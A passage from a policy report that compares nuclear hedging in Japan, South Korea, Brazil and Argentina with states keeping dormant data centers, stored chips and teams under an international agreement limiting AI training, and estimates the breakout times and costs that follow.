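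Samuels and Schoff agree with him and divide Japan's hedge into two parts. Through diplomacy, Japan gets Washington to confirm repeatedly that it would use nuclear weapons in Japan's defense. Japan also preserves the industrial foundation for a weapons program of its own. Samuels and Schoff connect the two by noting that after shocks such as China's test in 1964 and North Korea's in 2006, Japanese leaders reviewed or mentioned their nuclear options and then accepted American reassurance.

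Hughes (2007), in *Why Japan Will Not Go Nuclear (Yet)*, finds instead that Japan has never carried out hedging as a coherent national strategy, though he grants that its leaders made sure the constitution and other laws would not prevent it from building a bomb. Ministries responded to new threats by investing in the American alliance and in arms control, and support for an independent arsenal stayed negligible. Many separate organizations run the civilian program, so a government could hardly divert material without the public finding out.

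In *Japan's Nuclear Latency*, Albessard (2022) described Tokyo as having "cultivated" its nuclear latency and used it as diplomatic leverage to restrain China and North Korea and to get firmer guarantees from Washington. By 2026 he was more cautious. He still accepted that politicians' remarks could be read as signals to allies and adversaries, but wrote that nobody could prove a coordinated strategy at the highest level.

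Part of this dispute is about the definition of hedging. Sagan defines it by acts, so a government that protects a reactor program partly for its military potential is hedging, even if the next government cares only about electricity. Hughes looks for a strategy, which someone would have to coordinate across the utilities, the space agency and the defense ministry for decades. The retirement of the M-V supports Hughes, because solid-fuel rockets are lawful and directly useful for missiles, and a determined hedger would probably have paid to keep the largest one. The lack of warhead designers is weaker evidence than it looks, because a careful hedger would also avoid work that the NPT might forbid. On balance, the documents show that officials valued the option and sometimes used it in argument, but not that Japan accumulated plutonium because of it. The failure of Monju, the reactor closures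 after Fukushima and the shortage of storage explain most of the stock.

### The debate since 2025

In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi declined to confirm that the Three Non-Nuclear Principles would survive a revision of Japan's security strategy. A month later the press quoted an unnamed security adviser who thought Japan should have nuclear weapons. In July 2026 Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi said Japan could not avoid the topic of nuclear weapons, a rare statement from a serving minister (Johnson, *Japan ‘cannot avoid’ nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*, 2026). Takaichi told parliament in October that her government upheld the principles but that there was "still room for discussion" about their wording, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026).

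The leading proposal concerns American weapons. It would keep all three principles but state an exception admitting nuclear weapons in an emergency, according to Xinhua's *Japan mulls allowing nuclear weapons entry in emergencies in security policy review* (2026), which relays the Japanese agency Kyodo. This would be a modest change in substance, because Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada said in 2010 that a government facing such an emergency would have to decide for itself, and Takaichi's cabinet has reaffirmed his statement. The government may also drop a reference to the principles from its arms-export rules, according to UA.News' *Japan considers changing non-nuclear reference in arms transfer rules*.

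None of these proposals would lift the ban on producing nuclear weapons. They affect the diplomatic half of the hedge that Samuels and Schoff describe, and Albessard sees the debate mainly as an effort to strengthen the alliance. Nuclear-powered submarines could matter more for the industrial half. Takaichi said in October that her government would seriously consider them, according to *Koizumi uses China, Russia as pretext to adjust nuclear policy* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Standard safeguards agreements let a state remove nuclear material from routine inspection while the material fuels a naval reactor, so inspectors would find it harder to account for.

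Most of the public still supports the principles, but polls differ on the size of the majority. In April 2026, a poll by the newspaper Asahi found 75 percent in favor of keeping them and 21 percent in favor of revising them. An August poll by the broadcaster NHK found 59 percent in favor of keeping them, according to Tuổi Trẻ's *Nhiều bài toán khi Nhật muốn nới lỏng*. The revised strategy is due by the end of 2026.

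### What Japan gained and paid

The clearest gain from letting Japan keep its fuel cycle is that it seems to have helped bring a reluctant state into the NPT, though nobody can show that Japan would otherwise have stayed out. Japan signed the treaty in 1970 but ratified it only in 1976, after long debate and after the United States had given it much greater freedom to handle and reprocess nuclear fuel. Japan also insisted that the treaty be compatible with American nuclear protection.

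The American security guarantees are harder to attribute to Japan's nuclear hedging. President Johnson gave one in 1965, Condoleezza Rice gave another in Tokyo after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, and President Obama repeated it in 2009 and 2013. The United States had other reasons to defend Japan, and might have given the same guarantees to an ally with no plutonium. Evidence for such effects from statistical studies of many states with latent nuclear capability is mixed.

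Japan's approach has also had drawbacks. It has paid for an expensive reprocessing plant that has yet to open commercially, and its intentions are under permanent suspicion. In January 2026 two Chinese institutes attributed the talk of loosening nuclear constraints to "long-standing, carefully orchestrated efforts by Japan's right-wing forces". Montgomery and Yoshihara warn that exaggeration is normal in Chinese public diplomacy, but they think the underlying distrust is real. The treaty has nevertheless held for fifty years. Japan accepted stricter IAEA inspections early, in 1998, and has published its plutonium holdings every year since 1994, so its rivals know fairly well what nuclear material it has, even though they dispute its motives.

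### South Korea

South Korea once tried to build a bomb and has since sought fuel-cycle rights. President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons program in the early 1970s, after President Nixon withdrew one of the two American infantry divisions in the country. Park's government negotiated to buy a reprocessing plant from France and a research reactor from Canada. India's nuclear test in 1974 alerted American officials to the danger of such sales, and they threatened South Korea's reactor financing and its alliance with the United States. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and gave up the French plant early in 1976, and Park had suspended the program by the end of that year.

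In 1992 the two Koreas agreed not to have enrichment or reprocessing facilities, a much stricter limit than the NPT's. North Korea later built both. South Korean government scientists carried out small experiments without telling the IAEA. In 2004 South Korea admitted that some of these experiments, in 2000, had used lasers to enrich uranium, in tiny quantities but nearly to weapons grade. Samuels and Schoff cite the case as evidence that inspectors can easily miss work that small. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern about the failure to report but did not refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

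South Korea has one of the world's largest reactor fleets and buys its enriched uranium abroad. Its governments want to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel at home, and point out that Japan does so with American consent. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, subject to American law and the two countries' nuclear agreement. It also approved South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines. The official reason for enrichment and reprocessing is fuel supply, but Montgomery and Yoshihara note that a large majority of the public, and many conservative politicians, want the country to have its own nuclear weapons, so other states will find it hard to judge an enrichment plant on its civilian merits.

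Few benefits can be traced to Park's program. President Carter later shelved a plan to withdraw the remaining American ground troops, but new intelligence on the size of North Korea's army is enough to explain his decision. The program also did South Korea lasting harm. The United States gave Japan advance consent to reprocess spent fuel in 1988 but withheld it from South Korea for decades, partly because of Park's program. South Korea stayed in the NPT and built no weapon, although the unreported experiments broke its safeguards obligations.

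### Brazil and Argentina

Brazil and Argentina were rivals, and each had a latent but incomplete nuclear weapons capability. Both refused to join the NPT, which they considered discriminatory, and both built enrichment plants in secret. Argentina announced in 1983 that it had mastered enrichment by gaseous diffusion, in which uranium gas seeps through porous barriers. Brazil announced in 1987 that its navy had mastered enrichment with centrifuges. Brazil's military had also drilled a deep shaft in the Amazon that looked suitable for a nuclear test. Each had to consider that the other might be working toward a bomb, but neither is known to have built one.

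Argentina and Brazil began by showing each other their nuclear sites. Military rule ended in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and the new presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, set up a joint committee on nuclear policy. In 1987 Alfonsín invited Sarney to the Argentine enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and the next year Alfonsín visited Brazil's plant at Aramar. The visits let each side's specialists see how far the other had come, several years before any treaty obliged either country to admit inspectors. They could not prove that nothing was hidden elsewhere.

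In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. They also renounced nuclear explosions for peaceful work such as excavation, because nobody could distinguish the devices from weapons. To check compliance they founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country declares its nuclear material and plant designs to ABACC, which keeps the accounts and sends each country's inspectors to the other's sites. Most inspectors work in their own country's nuclear institutions, so they know what such a plant should look like. A further agreement in December 1991 brought in the IAEA, which inspects alongside ABACC and draws its own conclusions. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

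The nuclear option had given Argentina and Brazil technology that foreign suppliers refused to sell them, and a rough equality that may have made mutual concessions easier. It had also been expensive, and had brought years of restricted nuclear trade and a rivalry that neither could afford during the debt crisis of the 1980s. Their 1991 agreement let both keep their enrichment technology, and Brazil now enriches uranium commercially at Resende. The agreement has held, with some friction. In 2004 Brazil hid its centrifuges behind panels to protect their design, and the IAEA had to negotiate a way to check the plant without seeing them in full. Brazil is also building a nuclear-powered submarine, and has been negotiating with the IAEA since 2022 over how inspectors will account for its fuel.

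The mutual inspections between Brazil and Argentina are the most encouraging precedent for two states that want to limit AI training while both keep large computing industries. But theirs was an easy case, because they had not fought each other since 1852 and their new civilian governments each wanted to bring their own armed forces under control. The United States and China have much less trust to build on. A Chinese engineer inspecting an American data center could also learn useful commercial and military secrets, whereas Argentine visitors had little use for what they could learn at Brazil's Aramar nuclear site.

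## How dormant assets shorten the time to a prohibited training run

A state that decided to break out of a compute agreement would need a site with power, a supply of chips and a team, and could prepare all three at the same time. It would then have to install the chips before training the model. A dormant asset saves time only if the state would otherwise have had to wait for it.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list as open questions how long a state would take, from different starting points, to make advanced chips, build a data center or reach a given level of AI capability. Any worked example must therefore use assumed figures, but the method of calculation is old and well understood.

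### The formula

If the three preparations run side by side, the simplest estimate is

breakout time = max(site, chips, team) + installation + training

where "max" means the longest of the three. The reasoning comes from project planning. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, described a method they had developed with the chemical company DuPont, in which a job can start only when the slowest of the jobs before it has finished. Planners therefore take the maximum of parallel jobs and add up sequential ones. Kelley and Walker called a job critical if any delay to it would delay the whole project, and a floater if it had time to spare. They counted deliveries as jobs, so the wait for a shipment of chips belongs in the schedule too.

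The last term has a formula of its own:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. With 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization, a developer could complete about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in four months. At 30 percent, the rate that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues once suggested for language models, the same run would take more than five months. They use the same calculation in reverse to estimate how much computation went into past models. An inspector can count chips but usually has to guess utilization. Epoch AI's *Estimation* therefore recommends counting a model's operations directly when there is enough information to do so, but a rival government watching a secret run would not have that information.

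The total FLOP in this formula depends on what the state is trying to build. The run just described is about 400 times the cap in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The same 100,000 chips could exceed that cap in about seven hours, so a state with a large inference fleet could always exceed it within a day. Rivals would care more about how long the state would need to train a model that gave it a real advantage, and the example below assumes a run of that kind.

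### A worked example

Suppose a site takes 24 months to build and connect to power, chips take 9 months to arrive, and a team takes 3 months to assemble. Installation then takes 3 months and training takes 4. These figures are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A state that starts with nothing needs 24 + 3 + 4 = 31 months, since the chips can arrive and the team can assemble while the site is being built.

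| What the state already has | Slowest remaining preparation | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Site, 24 months | 31 months |
| Standby team | Site, 24 months | 31 months |
| Stored chips | Site, 24 months | 31 months |
| Stored chips and standby team | Site, 24 months | 31 months |
| Powered shell | Chips, 9 months | 16 months |
| Powered shell and standby team | Chips, 9 months | 16 months |
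| Powered shell and stored chips | Team, 3 months | 10 months |
| All three | None | 7 months |

Stored chips save no time without a shell, because they would sit in their boxes until the site was ready. The chips save six months if the state also has a shell, and nine if it has both a shell and a team. Each asset saves more time when the state also has the others. Alone, the shell saves 15 months and the chips and the team save none, but all three together save 24.

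The timing of a purchase is therefore a poor guide to its importance. If a government hired a team, then bought chips, and then built a shell, its breakout time would stay at 31 months through the first two steps and fall to 7 at the third. Its rivals might attribute the whole drop to the shell, although a shell alone would have cut the time only to 16 months.

An observer who counts only one asset can overestimate or underestimate how close a state is to a breakout. If foreign intelligence finds a warehouse of chips in a country with no spare powered sites, it may raise an alarm over a stock that has not brought a breakout any closer. If it finds a shell and assumes that the owner has yet to order chips, it will estimate 16 months when a hidden stock could have cut the time to 10. If a state already had both the shell and the chips, the last asset could be a team of a few hundred engineers,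 which would cut the time from 10 months to 7 and cost very little compared with the building.

### Which task is slowest

The conclusion that chips are useless without a shell assumes that the site is the slowest task, which is reasonable for large projects today. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2026, think the time needed to get power matters most. But a state in a hurry might build a site in much less than 24 months. If it could do so in 4 months while getting chips still took 9, its breakout time would be 16 months with or without a shell. Stored chips alone would cut that to 11 months, so they would be the main concern, and an empty building would be nearly harmless.

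Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a state outside the agreement that has enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit but is only starting to build its site. Finke cites about 4 months for the fastest such construction so far and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site. He therefore recommends that members be able to withdraw on 4 months' notice, so they can resume training before the outsider catches up. But how short the notice period must be depends on which assets the outsider already has. If it had a powered shell, it could install its chips immediately, and members who had to wait 4 months would start behind it.

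A state may also have more than one way to get a site. Distributed training splits one run among separate locations, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in it to let many data centers act as one. A state could then link existing sites instead of building a new one. It would choose the quickest route, so an estimate of the time it needs could be far too long if based only on new construction.

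### Rushing, overlapping and starting from an old model

Money can shorten most tasks, but only up to a point. Kelley and Walker called the shortest possible time for a job its crash duration, and illustrated this limit with ten workers assigned to a job with space for five. Speeding up one task also stops helping once another becomes the slowest. In this report's example, halving the site's construction time to 12 months cuts the total from 31 months to 19. Halving it again, to 6 months, saves only 3 more months because the state would then be waiting for chips. Rushed work is also more likely to go wrong, and any overrun on the slowest task delays the whole project.

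The formula underestimates the wait when the lengths of several tasks are uncertain. Suppose a site and a chip order are each equally likely to take 6 months or 12. Each takes 9 months on average, but the state has to wait for the later of the two. Three times out of four, at least one will take 12 months, so the average wait is 10.5 months. A finished shell removes one source of delay, which makes a breakout more predictable as well as quicker. That could matter to a government that expected to face sanctions or an attack during the breakout.

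On the other hand, the formula overestimates the time for a state that can start training with part of its equipment. Suppose the state with a powered shell receives its chips in three equal batches, in months 3, 6 and 9, and each batch takes three months to install. The state can begin training with the first batch in month 6, then add the second in month 9 and the third in month 12. By month 12 it has done three quarters of the work, and it finishes in month 13, whereas the formula gives month 16. In practice it would lose some of that gain, because engineers would have to reorganize the run each time they added chips.

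Stored chips also become outdated. Epoch AI estimates from past training runs that the hardware used in them became about 1.4 times faster each year. If that continued, chips that had spent two years in a warehouse would be about half as fast as new ones, and the same number of them would need 8 months for the training run instead of 4. The state with a shell and stored chips would then need 14 months, only 2 fewer than if it had ordered new chips. A hedging state would have to replace its stock regularly or keep a larger one.

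Unlike the other assets, retained model weights shorten the training itself. If an existing model could supply three quarters of the training that the state needed, the final stage would take one month instead of four. That would save three months whatever else the state had, cutting its breakout time from 31 months to 28 if it had no other assets and from 7 to 4 if it had all three. The second saving is much more serious for its rivals, who would lose almost half of the remaining time. Scher and colleagues address this route with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. But the weights would be just as useful to a state that had decided to break the limit, which 100,000 H100s would reach in about 42 minutes. A saving of three quarters may be generous, because it is uncertain how far extra training could take an old model.

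### When suppliers refuse to deliver

The example assumes that suppliers keep delivering for the whole nine months. Their governments would probably stop them if the breakout were discovered. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) models such interference for a state trying to build its first nuclear weapons. In its case study of about 200 tasks, an opponent chooses which ones to delay, for example through embargoes, and the state then rearranges its work to finish as early as it can.

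Brown and colleagues show that an opponent can sometimes delay a project most by targeting a task outside the critical path, the chain of jobs that determines the finishing date. In their illustration, the opponent can delay any critical task by two weeks, which delays the project by two weeks. The opponent can delay another task by six weeks, and because that task has two weeks to spare, the project slips by four. Military planners who saw the problem usually assumed that the best target was a critical task.

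How much a chip embargo delays a state depends on what the state has already built or stored. Suppose an embargo adds 12 months to chip delivery, perhaps because the state has to smuggle the chips. A state with no assets loses no time, since its chips arrive after 21 months, which is still before the site is ready. A state with a powered shell is delayed by the full 12 months, to 28 months. A state with a shell and enough stored chips is not delayed, because it already has the chips it needs.

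A longer embargo makes stored chips useful even without a shell. If the embargo added 24 months, a state with nothing would need 40 months, while a state with only stored chips would still need 31. A government that expected a strong response from suppliers might therefore buy chips first as insurance, even though they would save no time under normal conditions. If no chips could get through at all, whether the breakout happened might depend on the stored ones.

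### What other states would see

A hedge also changes which parts of a breakout are visible after the decision. For a state with no assets, the longest stage is construction, which satellites can observe and which requires large orders of electrical equipment. A state with a dormant shell did this visible work years earlier, lawfully, when nobody could tell what the building was for. Rivals may have photographed every stage, but the government had not yet made a decision for them to detect.

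If a state with no assets attempts a breakout and its rivals recognize it six months into construction, they have 25 of the 31 months left to respond. If the state had all three assets and its rivals noticed only when training started, they would have 4 of 7 months left. But if its chips had been in monitored storage, their removal could have alerted rivals on the first day, leaving them all 7 months, three more than before, even though the breakout takes just as long. How much those three months matter depends partly on how far one country is behind the other. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates from assumed figures that a country six months behind a paused rival would catch up in 12 months, or in only 4.4 if it had as much computing power as the rival.

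Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centers but expect tracking chips to be more reliable, partly because covert data centers may be hard to find and the chip supply chain is narrow. On that view, a state with a shell but no chips would still give some warning because it would have to get them from somebody, while a state that also had an undeclared stock of chips would give much less.

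Even if dormant chips are monitored, rivals might not get a clear warning of a prohibited training run. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows inference fleets of any size, so a state could notify inspectors that it was moving chips out of storage for a new commercial service. For three months, the installation would look the same as it would for a real service. Rivals would know about the chips from the start but might not have grounds to act until the training run began.

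## Empty data centers, reserved grid power and land

Stored chips save a state no time while it waits for a site. Microsoft had a commercial version of this problem in late 2025. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company might end up with chips in inventory that it could not plug in, and that this was already happening. He attributed the problem to a lack of sites rather than chips: "I don't have warm shells to plug into" (quoted in Redmondmag's *Generation AI*, 2025, and Tom's Hardware). A warm shell is roughly the same as a powered shell.

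Redmondmag attributes the shortage to electricity alone, but Nadella also mentioned how fast builders could finish sites near a power supply. He didn't say how many chips were waiting or for how long, but Microsoft, one of the richest companies in the world, was getting chips faster than it could get places to run them.

### From land to a working site

Land makes up around 1 percent of a data center's capital cost, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Specialist developers often buy plots, seek permits for several at once and sell the ready ones to technology companies. The industry calls a stock of such plots a land bank. A company that buys from a land bank can skip much of the process of acquiring land and permits. Information on how long that process takes is mostly private.

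Data centers need permits for such things as zoning, construction and generator emissions. Permit fees are even smaller than the price of the land, but a refusal can end a project. Opposition to data centers has grown in the United States. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that in June San Marcos became the first Texas city with a moratorium, and that in July New York's governor ordered a year-long pause on building the largest data centers. Hill County, also in Texas, dropped its moratorium after a month because a developer sued for $100 million. In China, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues note, the government can override local opposition and speed up permits.

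The site then needs a grid connection. Customers wait in an interconnection queue for the grid operator to study whether its network can supply them and what it would have to build first. A new data center in the United States usually waits one to three years, but the wait is about three years in California and up to seven in Northern Virginia. A site that depends on a new long-distance power line may wait much longer. IFP, an American think tank, wrote in early 2025 that such lines took ten years on average and sometimes more than twenty.

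A substation at the edge of the site uses transformers to lower the voltage of the incoming power. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and North American buyers now wait more than two years on average, and sometimes five. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the wait was about one year. A developer can order transformers while still in the queue for a grid connection, so the two waits partly overlap.

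Construction can be quick by comparison. The first phase of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at 147 megawatts (MW), had power after 13 months. Contractors put up the building and install the switchgear, backup generators, pumps and chillers. The building, power and cooling account for 20 to 30 percent of the capital cost of a finished data center, and chips and other computing equipment account for most of the rest. Before the site goes into use, engineers commission it by testing the power and cooling under an artificial load. Developers usually open large sites in phases, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a 100 MW data center takes a year to go from first operation to full capacity.

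Getting grid power is usually the slowest stage of building a data center in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American data center takes 30 months from approval to first operation if it waits for the grid, and 18 if it generates its own power. They started with the averages for 20 projects in Epoch AI's database, which were 25 and 13 months, and added five months to each because queues had lengthened and the database might favor fast projects. Their two final estimates average 24 months, the time assumed for a site in the worked example of a breakout. But they count from when a developer has its permits and knows where its power will come from, so a project that starts with bare land takes longer.

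### Generating power on site

A developer can avoid the queue by installing gas turbines or engines next to the data center. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power, because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. xAI's Colossus data center in Tennessee uses about 460 MW of gas turbines, and in the first phase xAI ran some of them before it had formal air permits.

On-site power also involves a wait, because turbine makers can't keep up with orders. Equipment for a typical American project takes one to two years to procure, and turbines of about 50 MW or more take two to three years or longer. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold its output through 2028. On-site power costs more than grid power in most places, and operators have little experience of keeping it reliable at the scale of a gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW. A hedging state could buy turbines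 early, store them, and plausibly describe them as emergency equipment for the public grid.

A government that had decided to break out of the agreement would also have options that companies lack. It could order a utility to serve one site first, as officials in the United Arab Emirates can already do with state-owned utilities. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the federal government put chosen customers ahead of others in line for scarce parts.

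New data centers wait for grid connections partly because operators plan for the few hours a year when demand peaks. The International Energy Agency estimates that American and European grids could take about 110 GW of new data centers if those centers cut their demand 1 percent of the time. A state could impose those cuts on the data centers or on other electricity users. A determined government would therefore probably need less time than commercial developers do to get a connection, although it would still have to run a line and install transformers wherever none existed.

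### The Texas queue

Developers often ask for more power than they will use. A company that wants one site may apply in several places and build wherever it gets power first. A speculator may apply without a customer, hoping to sell the project. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two thirds of data-center requests disappear when developers have to pay.

Texas is the extreme case. By August 2026, more than 1,800 projects were asking to connect to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which covers most of the state. The requests totaled over 474 GW, more than five times the highest demand the grid had ever served, and about 90 percent of them came from data centers. *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, from the energy advocacy group Life:Powered, cites much lower figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, which counts about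 3.4 GW of data centers operating in Texas, 4.7 GW under construction and nearly 29 GW planned.

On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers in the queue. ERCOT responded by pausing Batch Zero, its first group study of large power users, and stopped approving new data centers of 75 MW or more to draw power. On September 21 Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centers. Neither order stopped all development. The Tribune noted that the August pause did not apply to sites with their own power or places outside ERCOT's territory, such as El Paso.

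The environmental regulator resumed issuing permits on November 16, but as of November 28 there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* makes this point to correct some news outlets, which had reported that the whole freeze was over after permits resumed. On December 3 ERCOT still planned to finish the audit by December 10 and present it to the state's Public Utility Commission on December 17, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Only six of the more than 400 projects ERCOT had asked were then willing to publish their answers. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January, has promised a moratorium.

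In September, ERCOT sorted the requests, conditionally placing 204 projects (66.4 GW) in its top tier and 158 (127.9 GW) in a second tier, and excluding 373 (302.2 GW). According to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026), projects in the first two groups must still prove that they are ready to build, for example with a deed or lease and the necessary permits. A foreign analyst who used the Texas queue to measure American reserve capacity would greatly overestimate it. The top tier is only about a seventh of the total, and even that would equal nearly three quarters of the grid's record demand.

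Texas's measures against speculators would also make it harder for a private company to hold power in reserve. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, makes applicants prove that they control a site and disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state, according to *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026). The commission's staff has since proposed a standard contract with a minimum bill based on the peak demand a customer has reserved. The contract would also let ERCOT give some of that customer's transmission capacity to others in specified circumstances. Under these terms, the owner of an empty building would pay for power it was not using and might still lose some of its capacity. A government that wanted the reserve could pay the bill or exempt the site from the terms.

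### Idle data centers in China

In China, preparing the site is probably not the slowest step. China was not among the ten countries that Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled, but they judge that it has more than enough land and power for every chip it can plausibly make. China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, told Fortune (2025) after a tour of the country's AI industry that people there regarded power for data centers as a "solved problem", though she added that she was not an energy expert.

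An empty data center with power would therefore speed up an American breakout more than a Chinese one, unless China already had chips and nowhere to install them.

China has already had a large stock of unused capacity, though apparently not for strategic reasons. Local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators launched more than 500 AI data centers in 2023 and 2024, and over 150 were operating by early 2025, according to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*. Those 150 therefore took at most about 27 months from launch to operation, and many must have taken less, though gigawatt sites could take longer.

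Up to 80 percent of China's new computing resources were reportedly unused by March 2025, but the basis for that figure is weak. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) attributes it to a report by Caiwei Chen in MIT Technology Review, which took it from Chinese news outlets. But Chen also interviewed contractors, project managers and an executive at a server company, who described firms struggling to stay in business.

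Their accounts point to commercial mistakes. Property investment had slumped after the pandemic, and data centers looked like a replacement. Rents for AI chips then collapsed, and many sites were out of date before they were fully running, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*. Developers had also chosen remote places with cheap power, too far from the main AI hubs for services that must respond quickly.

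Distance matters much less for training, since no customer is waiting for a reply. The remote centers that failed as businesses were therefore better suited to training than to the work their owners needed. If a compute agreement had been in force in 2025, a suspicious rival would have seen large, idle, state-backed computing sites far from any customers. Business failure would still have been the better explanation. But unlike empty buildings, these sites had chips that could have been used for a prohibited run, whatever the owners had intended.

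Building has continued since then under closer direction from Beijing. In April 2026 the leadership made a national computing network one of six priority infrastructure networks, alongside water and electricity, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). The plan has eight national hubs and places more computing in regions with abundant wind and solar power, such as Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang. In August the company Envision opened a campus in Inner Mongolia with a planned capacity of 2 GW, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, which does not say how much was running. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, is also building gigawatt-scale parks.

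China's AI computing capacity reached 2,592 exaflops at the end of September, 146 percent more than a year earlier, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*, a Bulgarian report on an industry conference in Hunan. An exaflop here is 10^18 operations a second. If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals the capacity of about 2.6 million H100s. Fifty-two centers had more than 10,000 AI chips each.

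Chinese facilities also seem busier than they were in 2025. The industry ministry puts the utilization of computing facilities nationwide at 71.4 percent, according to Global Times' *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths*. Outsiders can't easily check this official figure, and it covers all computing, so it isn't directly comparable with the estimate for new AI centers. The government is linking computing platforms across 31 provincial-level regions to a national service and now monitors capacity throughout the country. Such a system could help China find spare machines quickly in a breakout, or account for them to inspectors in peacetime if it chose to share the data.

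### What an empty site costs to hold

A state could stop at several points on the way to a finished shell. It could hold only land with permits. It could also hold a serviced site, meaning land with a working substation and grid connection but no building. The estimate below compares these with a powered shell, each for 1 GW. It rests on these assumptions:

- The shell costs $12 billion in all, including $0.5 billion for land and $1 billion for the substation and connection. If a shell is 20 to 30 percent of the cost of a finished data center, the finished one would cost $40 billion to $60 billion.
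- The money could otherwise earn 6 percent a year after inflation, which is the cost of capital that Phillips-Robins and colleagues use for large technology companies.
- Everything except the land loses its value evenly over 15 years, the life they assume for buildings, power and cooling.
- Upkeep, guards, insurance and property tax cost 2 percent of the investment a year.
- The utility charges $5 a month for each kilowatt of reserved capacity.
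- An empty shell uses 10 MW to run pumps, controls and tests, at 7.5 cents a kilowatt-hour.

| Yearly cost, in millions of dollars | Land with permits | Serviced site | Powered shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return forgone on the investment | 30 | 90 | 720 |
| Loss of value | 0 | 67 | 767 |
| Upkeep, guards, insurance and tax | 10 | 30 | 240 |
| Reserved grid capacity | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Electricity | 0 | 0 | 7 |
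| Total | 40 | 247 | 1,794 |

Keeping a powered shell empty would thus cost about $1.8 billion a year. The weakest assumption in this estimate is the price of the building. If the building cost $8 billion, which may be more accurate for a country with cheaper construction, the annual total would fall to about $1.2 billion. If it cost $16 billion, the total would rise to about $2.4 billion. Any of these sums is small compared with the military budget of the United States or China.

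A serviced site saves more time per dollar than a finished building. In the United States, it would cost roughly $250 million a year and remove the wait for the grid, which is about 12 of the 30 months. Finishing the building would save up to 18 more months but add over $1.5 billion a year, at least four times as much for each month saved. Finishing it would be even worse value for a state with no stored chips. If the chips took nine months to arrive, the state could do the last nine months of construction while it waited, so doing that work in advance would save no time.

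Companies have little reason to leave a shell empty while they can get chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW data center full of current chips initially earns nearly $200 million a month. A 1 GW site would therefore earn about $2 billion in its first month at full capacity, more than it costs to hold the empty shell for a year.

A compute agreement could reverse that calculation. If it restricted chip production, owners might be left with halls they could not fill, creating unplanned dormant capacity. A government would then only have to persuade the owners not to convert or abandon the buildings. Since construction would already be paid for, that might cost little more than upkeep, electricity and the grid charge, about $300 million a year per gigawatt.

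### What only AI training needs

The equipment inside the building is the best clue to its purpose. AI chips need far more power in a small space than ordinary servers. Nvidia's B200 draws up to 1,000 watts, almost as much as an American household uses on average. A cabinet with 72 of them needs 72 kilowatts for the chips alone, whereas a conventional server cabinet typically draws about 10 kilowatts in total. Air can't easily remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates attached to the chips. This requires pipes, pumps and heat exchangers in the building. The floors must also be strong enough for very heavy cabinets.

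Training also needs a lot of optical fiber within the site, because thousands of chips have to exchange results continually. If the operator splits a run among several sites, the fiber between them matters too. A data center that runs models for customers can use slower links between its chips but needs good connections to the cities where the customers live.

The features of an empty data center go out of date. A shell designed for 2023 chips may lack the cooling that 2026 chips need, and refitting it would use up some of the time it was meant to save. A careful state might leave the cooling unfinished until it knew which chips it would install.

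Almost any heavy industry could use land, water, gas turbines, transformers and a large grid connection, and the transformers and the connection are among the slowest things to get. An aluminum smelter can use hundreds of megawatts around the clock, as an AI data center does. IFP counted 74 American coal plants, with 35 GW of capacity, due to retire by the end of 2029, and recommended such sites for AI because they already have much of the electrical infrastructure. A state could keep a smelter or a closed power station connected for ordinary industrial reasons and add the building and liquid cooling only after deciding to break out. It would avoid the wait for a grid connection, but construction would still take months and be visible to foreign satellites.

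## Stored chips and components

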